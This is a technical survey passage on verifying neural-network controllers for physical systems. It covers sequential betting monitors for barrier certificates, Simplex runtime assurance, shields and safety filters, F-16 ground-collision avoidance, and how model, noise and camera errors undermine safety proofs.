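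The theorem requires every check to finish on time, and some checks could have taken longer than 100 milliseconds even though the average was 16. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks can slow down when the system operates near the certificate's boundary, where the cone meets many pieces. A late warning is also most dangerous there, and they acknowledge that a fail-safe may then react too late.

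For a small network, a static proof can also take less computation overall. The monitor takes 2.5 milliseconds per step. At ten steps per second, it uses as much computing time in 33 minutes as SEEV needed to verify the smallest certificate, which needs to be done only once.

A longer horizon gives an earlier warning, but the cone then includes more states that the satellite would never have visited. For the 8-layer network, the monitor flagged 1.5% of runs with a horizon of 40 steps (4 seconds) and about half with a horizon of 20 seconds.

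### Betting against a barrier certificate

With noise, the certificate's value can rise in a single step without violating the condition, which concerns only the average. The monitor can't repeat the step from the same state to estimate that average, so it has to collect evidence over many steps.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, do this with a sequential test, which anyone may stop at any time. It works like a gambler who bets that the barrier will rise. Here B is a stochastic barrier function, nonnegative and scaled to be at least 1 at every unsafe state. The gambler starts with wealth 1. Before each step, the monitor chooses a stake λ from past data, and after the step it multiplies the wealth by

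1 + λ·(B(next state) − B(current state)).

If the certificate is valid, no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, so an alarm triggered at that level has at most an α chance of going off falsely during the whole run.

With α = 0.05, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20. If every step multiplies the wealth by 1.1, it is 19.2 after 31 steps and 21.1 after 32, so the alarm goes off at step 32. A single factor of 0.9 slightly more than cancels a factor of 1.1, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so brief fluctuations rarely trigger an alarm.

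Whether step 32 is early enough depends on B's starting value. The wealth must never become negative, and B can fall to 0 in one step, so the stake can be at most 1/B. A factor of 1.1 therefore requires B to rise by at least 10%. If B starts at 0.04 and rises by exactly 10% per step, it is at 0.84 when the alarm comes, still below the unsafe level of 1. If it starts at 0.06, it passes 1 at step 30, before the alarm. In general, if B rises at every step, the wealth can't exceed the ratio of B's present value to its starting value. A system whose B starts at 0.05 or higher and rises at every step can therefore become unsafe before the alarm.

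When B rises and falls during a run, the monitor has more opportunities, because it can bet during the rises and stop during the falls. Cao and colleagues set the stake from the recent changes in B, giving older changes less weight, and bet nothing if the weighted sum is negative. Without this discounting, an early fall in B could mask a later rise. They compare this adaptive rule with a direct rule that always stakes 1/B, which makes the wealth equal to B divided by its starting value.

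The alarm threshold can also vary over a run of fixed length. A patient threshold starts high and falls to 1/α by the end, which suppresses early false alarms. An impatient threshold starts low and rises to 1/α, which allows earlier detection but weakens the guarantee. In 400-step tests with α = 0.05, the impatient threshold raised the bound on false alarms from 5% to 13.6%.

### Alarms on valid and invalid barriers

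Cao and colleagues tested the monitor from 1,000 initial states per system, with 1,000 runs from each. With the adaptive rule and a constant threshold, the results were:

| System | Barrier | Highest alarm rate from any initial state | Initial states with an alarm rate above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-variable polynomial system | valid | 0.9% | 0% |
| Van der Pol oscillator | valid | 0% | 0% |
| Same oscillator with an extra push from step 100 | invalid | 92.0% | 82.1% |
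| Polynomial oscillator with a learned controller | invalid | 96.3% | 79.0% |

The false-alarm rates stay well within the 5% bound. On the two invalid barriers, the direct rule exceeded 5% for only 18% and 24% of the initial states, so the adaptive rule detects problems from a much wider range of initial states.

The highest alarm rates make detection look more reliable than it is. On each system, the monitor with the patient threshold raised an alarm in only 47% of all runs with an invalid barrier.

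An alarm also doesn't mean that the system is about to become unsafe. The pushed oscillator stayed in its safe set in all of the million runs, although nearly half of them raised an alarm. With the learned controller, 42.9% of the runs became unsafe, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%.

A valid barrier can also allow unsafe runs that raise no alarm. If B starts at 0.3, the certificate guarantees only a 70% chance of staying safe. Failures in up to 30% of runs would be consistent with that guarantee, and the monitor may not detect them.

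The 5% limit applies to each run separately. Over 100 runs, a monitor with a valid certificate could raise five false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 100 runs below 5%, an engineer could use α = 0.0005 for each run. The alarm threshold would then be 2,000, and growth by a factor of 1.1 per step would take 80 steps to reach it instead of 32.

### A robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model

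Cao and colleagues also monitored a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A state counted as unsafe if the arm was outside a fixed box around its workspace.

For each task, they trained a barrier on 20 runs without faults. Its input had 134 variables, including the positions and velocities of the joints and the positions of the objects, which is far too many to check on a grid. They then introduced six faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 90 or 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force, and ran each fault from ten initial states per task.

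When the monitor raised an alarm, a protective stop locked the arm. The results for the 180 faulty runs were:

| | No stop | Stop at the alarm | After correcting the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm left the box | 83 | 19 | 1 |
| Task completed | 12 | 10 | 101 |

The monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average to evaluate the barrier and update the wealth, and the arm received a command every 50 milliseconds. In one run with the bottle, the monitor raised the alarm 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds, before the arm would have left the box.

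In most of the 19 remaining cases, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before the wealth reached the threshold. These were mainly runs with a strong push or commands rotated by 137 or 180 degrees. The figures above come from an impatient threshold. With a constant threshold, the arm left the box in 40 runs instead of 19.

The impatient threshold has a weaker guarantee. Cao and colleagues set α to 0.1, and with this threshold their theorem guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most about 27%. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm, but 30 runs are too few to establish that the rate is low.

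For the last column, they used the monitored runs to estimate how each fault changed the arm's response, then corrected the model's commands accordingly, without retraining π0.5. As in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, data from the monitored runs improved the controller, but the corrected controller again has no proof of safety.

### How long detection can take

The bound on false alarms doesn't limit missed detections. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which detection is likely. It presents a betting monitor similar to the one Cao and colleagues published in the same month, but for a wider range of certificates, including reach-avoid supermartingales. At each step, the monitor subtracts the allowed change from the observed change and divides by the largest possible fall, so the score is at least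 −1.

Suppose the average score is at least s > 0 throughout a violation and no score exceeds 1. If the monitor starts with its full wealth of 1 and uses a stake of s/2, it raises an alarm within N steps with probability at least 1 − γ, provided

N ≥ (8/s²)·ln(1/(α·γ)).

With α and γ both 0.05, detecting a violation with s = 0.1 takes about 4,800 steps, or 8 minutes at ten steps per second. Detecting one with s = 0.01 takes about 480,000 steps, or 13 hours. The result also holds only if the stake suits the size of the violation. Because nobody knows that size in advance, Giacobbe and colleagues divide the wealth among several strategies.

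A violation may also begin long after the monitor starts, when losing bets have already reduced its wealth. The monitor therefore keeps part of its wealth in reserve for new bets. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points to a related remedy, which is to turn the test into a detector for a change that begins at an unknown time. This can be done with any test of this kind.

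In experiments with 50 runs each, Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the stake. One weights past scores equally, one favours recent scores, and one favours scores from nearby states:

| Change to the system | Share of steps with a violation | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating in a building 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Controller feedback 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
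| Controller feedback 20% weaker | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last three columns show the number of runs with an alarm. In the building, the certificate failed only in part of the state space, and the monitor missed the violation unless it gave less weight to scores from elsewhere. Even then, detection took a median of 3,043 steps. With feedback 5% weaker, the certificate failed at every step, but by so little that each version of the monitor raised no alarm in more than half the runs.

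After changing the systems' dynamics, they also tested 16 neural controllers and certificates that Badings and colleagues had trained. When the monitor checked only whether the certificate's expected value rose, it raised an alarm in 43% of the runs if it favoured nearby states and in about 11% otherwise. When it checked for a small required decrease instead, every version raised an alarm in more than 70% of the runs. Requiring the certificate to fall by a clear margin, rather than only not to rise, therefore gives the monitor more to detect. It also gives a grid verifier more room to prove the condition.

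## Switching to a backup controller: runtime assurance in tests and in service

A monitor's warning prevents an accident only if something acts on it in time. Engineers fitted the F-16 fighter with six different systems that warned pilots of an impending crash into the ground. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and some pilots found the early warnings so annoying that they ignored them or switched the systems off. Runtime assurance lets software override the controller, which may be a pilot, a conventional autopilot or a neural network.

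### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, a runtime assurance design from the 1990s, has three parts:

- An advanced controller performs the task. It can be a neural network, and nobody needs to have verified it.
- A backup controller is usually simpler and less capable, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe from certain states.
- A decision module chooses at every step which controller's command reaches the system.

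The decision module has to switch to the backup controller early, because a vehicle's inertia could otherwise carry it into an unsafe state even after the switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states, none of which violates a safety limit. If the backup takes over in one of these states, the system stays within the set.

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. A state with speed v and distance d is recoverable if d is at least v²/10. During braking, d − v²/10 stays constant, so the car remains in the recoverable set until it stops. If switching takes 0.1 seconds, the car travels another 2 m before it starts to brake. The decision module must therefore switch to the backup at least 42 m before the obstacle.

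A real switching rule needs more margin. If the advanced controller could be accelerating at 3 m/s² during the delay, the distance rises to 43.2 m. If the decision module reads the state only every 0.1 seconds, that adds about 2 m, because the car gets that much closer between readings. A common rule is to shrink the recoverable set by the farthest the state can move in one time step and to switch as soon as the state leaves the smaller set. A certificate monitor like the one Henzinger and colleagues built can also trigger the switch, if it looks at least 4.1 seconds ahead in this example.

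*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two views of what engineers must verify. In one, they rigorously verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, so that an advanced controller that could not pass certification by itself can still fly. In the other, they assume nothing about the backup and check its plans during operation. In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for using runtime assurance to bound the behavior of complex functions in unmanned aircraft. A 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general.

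### Shields, filters and blending

Unlike Simplex, which hands over control completely, a shield replaces single actions. If an obstacle is on the left and the network outputs "turn left", the shield might substitute "turn right" for that step and leave the next action unchanged if it is safe.

A safety filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies a barrier condition. For the car, the barrier can be the spare distance s = d − v²/10. A typical condition is that s may shrink by at most 50% of its present value per second, so it never reaches zero. At 20 m/s, an acceleration of u changes s at a rate of −20 − 4u, so the condition is −20 − 4u ≥ −0.5s. Ignoring the switching delay, the filter then allows:

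| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance | Highest acceleration the filter allows | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² | no intervention |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | no intervention |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | no intervention |
| 42 m | 2 m | −4.75 m/s² | full braking |

When the car is 60 m away and the network already brakes at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. If the network accelerates instead, the filter substitutes braking at 2.5 m/s², the nearest command it allows. The filter intervenes earlier but more gently than Simplex. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) adds that a filter can enforce several constraints at once, whereas a switching design generally handles one or a few.

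Blending mixes the two commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the backup a weight of e^(−βh), where h measures how far the system is from the edge of its recoverable set and β is a constant. With β = 1, the backup's weight is 5% at h = 3, 50% at h = 0.7 and 100% at h = 0.

### Checking the backup's plan online

Proving a backup safe in advance can be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking a concrete plan at every step:

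1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup extends that command into a full plan, such as "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop".
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe and ends in a state where the system can stay safe forever, the module stores it and executes its first command.
4. Otherwise the module discards the plan and continues with the one it stored earlier.

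With the car 60 m from the obstacle, the plan in step 2 stops it about 17 m short, so the module accepts the plan. At 43 m the same plan would end in a collision, so the module follows the stored plan and brakes. Safety follows by induction, because the stored plan is safe at the start, what remains of a safe plan after each step is still safe, and only another safe plan can replace it. The proof holds even if both controllers are wrong. If a check takes too long, the system keeps following the stored plan.

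Mehmood and colleagues simulated 12 robots crossing a circle to the opposite side. The decision module rejected the proposed plan 10 times, and all the robots arrived, staying at least 1.724 units apart against a required minimum of 1.7. In a second simulation, with 240 state variables, 15 F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, against a required minimum of 1,500. The learned component here was the backup, a set of neural networks for collision avoidance. The advanced controller was an ordinary autopilot that flew to waypoints.

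The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft on a laptop. Simulating 15 aircraft one after another would reduce that to less than four times, so the laptop could check only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. A real fleet would need parallel or faster computation to have new plans accepted regularly.

### Shielding only where a proof failed

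In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues combine a shield with offline verification. They trained more than 250 controllers for each of two simulated navigation tasks. On the simpler task, Particle World, the five best controllers had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five.

An ordinary shield prevented all collisions in the tests, but it had to check every action, which made the controller 31 to 40 times slower even though the shield changed only 5% to 11% of actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore look for input regions where the controller needs no shield. A sampling method first divides the inputs into regions that look safe and regions that don't. The solver Marabou then tries to prove that the first group is safe, and any region with a counterexample is reclassified as unsafe. Since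 this left about 60,000 small unsafe regions, a clustering step merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, so the shield sometimes runs where it isn't needed, which slows the controller but doesn't make it less safe.

In Particle World, the shield then had to run on 29% to 45% of steps, and the slowdown fell to between 13 and 22 times. The proofs took about two hours per controller on a cluster with 160 processors. For the second task, in which a robot navigates without a map, Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs to save time, so those results have only the sampling method's statistical guarantee. The slowdown in that task fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times.

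### Learning to rely on the backup

Runtime assurance can also protect a system during training, when a learning controller tries bad actions, but the controller may learn to depend on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers on a simulated pendulum and on spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. They compared switching against filtering, and precomputed recoverable sets against simulating the backup controller. They tested the trained controllers with and without runtime assurance.

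The table gives average success rates for controllers trained with PPO and a switching override that simulates the backup:

| Task | Penalty for each override in training | Success with override | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | no | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | no | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | yes | 89% | 92% |

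In the 2D docking task, the controllers had clearly come to rely on the override. Whether this happened also depended on the random seed. Penalizing each override made this reliance less likely but didn't prevent it.

Training without any override and penalising safety violations was the most consistently effective approach across all the experiments. That is an option in simulation, where a crash does no damage. Among the overrides, switching with a precomputed recoverable set worked best. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to its late interventions, which leave the controller more room to explore.

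They also tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and found comparisons that favoured the safe methods, for example by giving them easier starting states. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for this. Success rates from a single study of runtime assurance therefore deserve some caution, especially if the study used few random seeds.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

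The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the longest service record of these systems. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014. It follows the Simplex design, with the human pilot as the advanced controller. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, unless the pilot overrides it.

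Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes an F-16 whose student pilot did not respond to the instructor's calls to recover. Auto GCAS acted at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, with the aircraft in a dive of about 55 degrees. Pulling out of such a dive at a constant speed and 5 g takes about 3,800 feet of altitude. The aircraft loses about 900 more feet for every second before the pull-up begins, so the system has to act well above the ground.

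After a rescue in July 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and reports that more than 600 F-16s have the system. Ground collisions had accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

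These saves are strong evidence that an automatic override can work for years in service, although counting saves leaves out any failures or unnecessary interventions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) ranked avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The history of the earlier warning systems explains this order, because a system can't prevent crashes if pilots have switched it off.

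Engineers ran more than 2,000 automatic recoveries during tests in 2010, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. They later adjusted the path predictions and altitude buffers, partly to reduce nuisance activations. The official accounts that include the number of saves don't include the rate of nuisance activations in service. Fighter Sweep interviewed current and former F-16 pilots, who all liked the system, but this is at best indirect evidence that nuisance activations are rare.

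### Newer tests in the air and in orbit

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested their blending system, Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. At each moment, Guardrails simulated this turn from the current state to calculate how close the aircraft would come to a limit on altitude or position.

The turn's radius is v²/(g·tan φ), where φ is the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 km, so an aircraft flying straight at a no-fly zone must start the turn at least that far away. At 75 degrees the radius falls to 1.1 km, but the pilot feels 3.9 g instead of 2 g.

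Over five flights and 14 tests, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14, although the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails limited only the commanded g-force, and the aircraft's response was more complicated than the simple model assumed.

An AI pilot can also fly the X-62, but a human flew it in all these tests. In earlier tests, also with a human at the controls, Guardrails stopped a quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h before it reached a virtual wall.

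Hobbs and colleagues flew a learned controller on a satellite about the size of a shoebox. A neural network had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. After about 1,250 seconds, the Sun came too close to the target, so the network correctly turned the sensor away and missed the pointing requirement. A separate monitor had predicted declining performance from about 900 seconds. This gave nearly six minutes' warning of a lost observation, not of danger to the satellite. Hobbs and colleagues left results for the safety override to future work, so the published results support only the controller and the monitor.

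*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) combined a learned controller with a conventional one and a safety filter on the movements of the control surfaces. In simulations where an F-18 had to recover from loss of control, this combination gave the best overall trade-off of the controllers tested.

### Does a backup avoid the scaling problem?

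Runtime assurance doesn't require engineers to verify the learned controller, so its network can be any size. The number of state variables still matters, because engineers have to determine which states are recoverable. The largest possible recoverable set contains every state from which some sequence of actions avoids danger. Finding it generally requires solving a partial differential equation over the whole state space, which Singletary and colleagues point out is impractical in high dimensions. Their model of the aircraft has eight state variables, for which the grid used earlier would need about 7 × 10^20 cells.

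In practice, engineers accept a smaller recoverable set that is easier to describe or check. If the system and the backup are linear, the set can be an ellipsoid, as in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017). Describing an ellipsoid centred on the target state takes only 21 numbers for six state variables and 78 for twelve, and the decision module checks a state by evaluating one quadratic formula. Mehmood and colleagues note that there is no comparably direct method for nonlinear systems.

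Another approach is to check only the current state, by simulating the backup from it. The 180-degree turn at 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank takes about 37 seconds, or 370 simulation steps of 0.1 seconds. The computation per step grows modestly with the number of variables, so this approach avoids the exponential growth. The simulation must end in a state from which the backup is known to stay safe, such as a parked car or aircraft flying away from one another.

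Reduced models also help. Singletary and colleagues modeled the aircraft as a point mass with eight variables, while the F-16 model that Mehmood and colleagues used has 16. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives the switching rule for each component separately, using assumptions about what the other components will do. This resembles the small-gain proofs for convoys.

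All these methods can classify a state as unrecoverable even if another manoeuvre would avoid the danger. If the car could miss the obstacle by swerving 2 m sideways instead of braking, the swerve would take 0.9 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², so the car could wait until it is about 20 m away instead of 42. But a backup that swerves must account for the car's sideways position and speed, its heading and the traffic in the next lane. Braking is a good backup partly because two variables are enough to predict its outcome.

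Disturbances make the check harder because the decision module must then consider every path the system might take. For seven robots with 28 state variables in total, Mehmood and colleagues did this in about 2 milliseconds, but the robots' dynamics were linear. They consider the same computation intractable for large nonlinear systems. Their simulation with 240 variables had no disturbances. Runtime assurance therefore avoids the exponential growth in computation only when the backup's behaviour is easy to predict. Otherwise the engineer has to solve the original verification problem for the backup instead of the learned controller.

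### Lost performance and frequent switching

A weak backup forces the system to stay far from danger. If the car's backup could brake at only 2.5 m/s², it would have to take control 82 m before the obstacle instead of 42 m. On the X-62, Guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, which Singletary and colleagues list as a limitation. Checking plans while the system runs can reduce this extra distance. In a simulation with four aircraft, collision-avoidance neural networks acting alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. With black-box Simplex, the minimum was 1,600 feet, still above the limit of 1,500, and the aircraft flew much straighter paths.

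Control can also pass back and forth between the advanced controller and the backup. If the decision module returns control as soon as the danger is over, the advanced controller may steer straight back towards the limit. When the X-62's pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup or a steeper blending curve would have damped the motion but left the pilot with less control. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists rapid switching, or chattering, as a drawback of safety filters.

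In an extreme case, the backup is in control most of the time. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers that choose both an action and the time until the next one. With fixed timing on a pendulum, the override acted on 80.6% of steps, and the system in effect reverted to a conventional linear controller. One remedy is to use separate thresholds for switching to the backup and switching back. Another is to pass information from the safe controller to the advanced one so that fewer handovers are needed, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) attributes to an earlier design called Neural Simplex.

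### Tasks without a safe fallback

A car can often stop and a robot arm can lock its joints, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in circles that don't intersect until a human intervenes, but they can do this only while their fuel lasts. A satellite can turn its solar panels towards the Sun and wait for instructions, but its mission stops while it waits. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish backups that only prevent an accident from those that can also complete the mission.

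A good manoeuvre helps only if the decision module has the information to choose it. Auto GCAS needs only the aircraft's own state and a map, because the ground doesn't move. To avoid another aircraft, a system must also know where that aircraft is and what it is about to do. AFRL successfully flight-tested a combined system for avoiding both ground and mid-air collisions in 2017, but later reported that the system could not enter service because the aircraft had no suitable data link to share their positions and speeds.

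## What the guarantees assume about the real system

A static proof concerns a mathematical model of the system. For a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM), it usually rests on five assumptions about the real one:

1. The function f predicts the next state correctly.
2. The noise follows a known distribution.
3. The controller receives the exact state.
4. The unsafe set contains every state that would cause harm.
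5. The verifier makes no numerical errors.

If any of these assumptions is false, the system may fail more often than the proved bound allows, even if the proof is correct. Engineers can allow for limited errors in the model, noise, sensors and arithmetic by requiring the certificate to hold with a larger margin. But no margin protects against a kind of harm that the unsafe set leaves out. In the robot arm test, a state counted as unsafe only if the arm left a fixed box, so crushing the bowl inside the box would have counted as safe.

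### How a model error uses up the margin

Suppose the real system moves to a state at distance e from the one the model predicts. The certificate V can then be higher than predicted by up to L_V·e, where L_V is its Lipschitz constant. If V falls in expectation by δ in the model, it is certain to fall in reality only if

L_V·e < δ.

For the pendulum with a required probability of 99%, L_V is at least 330. If V falls by 0.05 per step, the model's prediction of the next state can be off by at most 0.00015, or about 0.009 degrees if the whole error is in the angle. A real model's error could easily be larger. For example, if its angular acceleration is off by 0.1 radians per second squared and a step lasts 0.05 seconds, the next velocity is off by 0.005 radians per second, which can raise V by 1.65. From an initial state V can fall by at most 1, so no certificate of this kind has enough margin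 there to absorb that error.

Logarithmic certificates tolerate much more error. Their L_V can be as low as about 15, so the same error raises the value by about 0.08, and a certificate that falls by 0.5 per step keeps most of its margin.

Sensor errors affect the system through the controller, so a state reading that is off by q can raise V by up to L_V·L_f·L_π·q. If L_f and L_π are both 1, a sensor error of 0.005 uses up as much margin as the same error in the dynamics. In their monitoring tests, Giacobbe and colleagues applied much larger sensor offsets, from 0.30 to 0.40, to linear systems.

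A grid verifier can account for a known bound e on the model error by requiring V to fall by more than τ·K + L_V·e at each grid point. But if L_V·e is half of δ, a grid over six state variables needs 64 times as many points, the same increase as from halving δ.

All these figures are worst cases, because V may not be steep in the direction of the error. The certified probability is also only a lower bound on the true probability, which dynamic programming could in principle compute exactly, as *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) notes. A model error can therefore invalidate the certificate without making the system unsafe.

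### Certificates with a margin for model error

*ConDR* (2026) measures how much a built-in margin helps in a pursuit task. A neural network learns which states are safe for an evader, and a safety filter uses the network to correct the evader's actions. The tests multiplied the pursuer's speed by 1 + M and the evader's by 1 − M, while the filter still used the original speeds.

The experiment compared networks trained with margins of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, with three to five random seeds each. Each network's collision rate stayed the same until M roughly equalled its margin, then rose. The network without a margin failed almost as fast as one trained with DeepReach, an existing method. However, larger margins reduced the overlap between the learned safe set and the true one, roughly linearly.

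This agrees with the theory behind the margin, but the evidence comes from one task and few seeds. The learned function also violates its required inequality at some states, though less often with larger margins. The tolerance was therefore only measured for these networks, and proving it would also require a verifier.

In continuous time, a barrier condition can stop model errors from accumulating. Suppose a filter lets a safety margin shrink by at most a fraction α of its current value per second, and the model's rates of change are wrong by up to γ. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) restates a known result that the system can then leave the certified region by at most L·γ/α, where L bounds the slope of the barrier.

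For the car from the previous section, the spare distance is s = d − v²/10, and the filter lets s shrink by at most 50% per second. At 20 m/s, an error of 1 m/s in speed changes s by 4 m. If the brakes deliver 0.5 m/s² less than the filter commands, s can therefore shrink up to 4 × 0.5 = 2 m/s faster than the filter allows, and can fall below zero by up to 2/0.5 = 4 m. Treating the obstacle as 4 m closer restores the guarantee, provided the brakes can respond to commands slightly above 5 m/s².

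### Measuring the error

Engineers can choose such a margin only if they know how wrong the model can be. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) defines the barrier shortfall as the safety value the model predicts for the next state minus the value at the state the system actually reaches. Each measurement gives the shortfall at only one state. The shortfall at two states can differ by up to H·(a + â) times the distance between them, where H is the barrier's Lipschitz constant and a and â limit how strongly the next state depends on the current one in the real system and in the model, respectively.

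With the pendulum's H of 330 and both other constants equal to 1, the shortfall can differ by 0.66 between states 0.001 apart. Covering the whole state space with measurements would therefore need a very fine grid, which brings back the exponential growth. The engineer also has to know the value of a for the real system, so the method still relies on an assumption about that system, though a weaker one than an exact model.

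*Neural Barriers* (2026) trains a network to estimate an unknown disturbance from consecutive state readings, and bounds the estimate's error by

L/2 + (L_h + 2)·q.

Each reading can be wrong by up to q, so the measured change between two readings can be wrong by up to 2q. The disturbance may also vary during the time step, which adds up to L/2, where L limits how fast it varies. Evaluating the network at the measured state instead of the true one adds up to L_h·q, where L_h is the network's Lipschitz constant. With q = 0.01, L = 0.02 and L_h = 3, the error is at most 0.06. This bound holds with the probability that both readings are accurate to within q.

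### When the noise differs from the model

A rare disturbance missing from the noise model can invalidate a supermartingale. Suppose that in one step out of 1,000, a gust throws the pendulum from a state where V is 1 to an unsafe state where V is 100. This adds about 0.1 to the expected next value, twice the 0.05 decrease assumed earlier. Over 20 steps, gusts alone would cause about 2% of runs to fail, although the certificate allows only 1%.

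One remedy is to require the expected decrease to hold for a range of noise distributions. If the true distribution can differ from the assumed one by at most η in the probability of any event, and V stays between 0 and 100, the expected next value of V can be at most 100η higher than under the assumed distribution. A margin of 0.05 therefore covers an η of up to 0.0005. This is too small if the assumed distribution omits a gust with a probability of 0.1%, since η is then at least 0.001.

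Sampling the disturbances, as Wu and colleagues do, avoids assuming a distribution, but the samples must come from the same conditions as later operation.

When noise is unbounded, *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) relaxes its definition of safety, requiring the system to stay safe for a fixed number of steps with at least a chosen probability. The time limit matters because unbounded noise may be able to push the system into danger at any step, and even a tiny risk at each step adds up over a long run.

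### Controllers that act on camera images

A controller that uses a camera receives an image instead of the state, so a verifier needs a model of the image the camera would produce in each state. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), a framework for verifying automated aircraft landing, names the lack of such models as a central challenge. The monitor for the robot arm avoided the problem because its barrier took joint and object positions as input.

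*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) studies a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan that taxis down a runway at 5 m/s. A camera on the right wing films the runway. From a downsampled image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, and the steering angle is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The goal was to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and that the controller guides it towards the centre. The method adds a second network, an image generator, which turns a position and heading into a runway image. Together, the two networks form a single function that a verifier can check, with position and heading as inputs and the steering angle as output.

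The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) lists further simplifications in the earlier work. That work replaced the original image generator with a smaller network, so the verified images approximated the original generator's output, which itself only approximated real images. The combined network had seven layers. The earlier work also assumed that the controller acts once per second. In one second the aircraft travels 5 m, and a heading error of 10 degrees moves it 0.87 m sideways. The 2024 work therefore verifies the aircraft's motion in continuous time.

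Under the steering rule, the aircraft can settle on a straight path only where the network's estimates make φ zero. If the position estimate is always 1 m too far to the right and the heading estimate is correct, the aircraft settles 1 m to the left of the centreline. That violates the second property, though perhaps not the first. If shadows or wet tarmac cause such an error and the generator never produces images with those conditions, the verifier can't detect it.

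*NNLander-VeriF* replaces the learned generator with camera geometry. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a runway 30 m wide appears 30 pixels wide at 1,000 m and 60 pixels wide at 500 m. This relation is exact for an ideal camera and doesn't depend on training data. It determines where the runway's edges appear in the image, but the pixel values also depend on weather and lighting.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) returns to the taxiing aircraft with a learned stochastic model. Its second test is a braking task, in which one network estimates distance from each camera frame and another, with layers of 400 and 300 units, controls the braking. A stochastic model can represent the different images a camera may record from the same position, but someone still has to show that it gives rare images the right probability.

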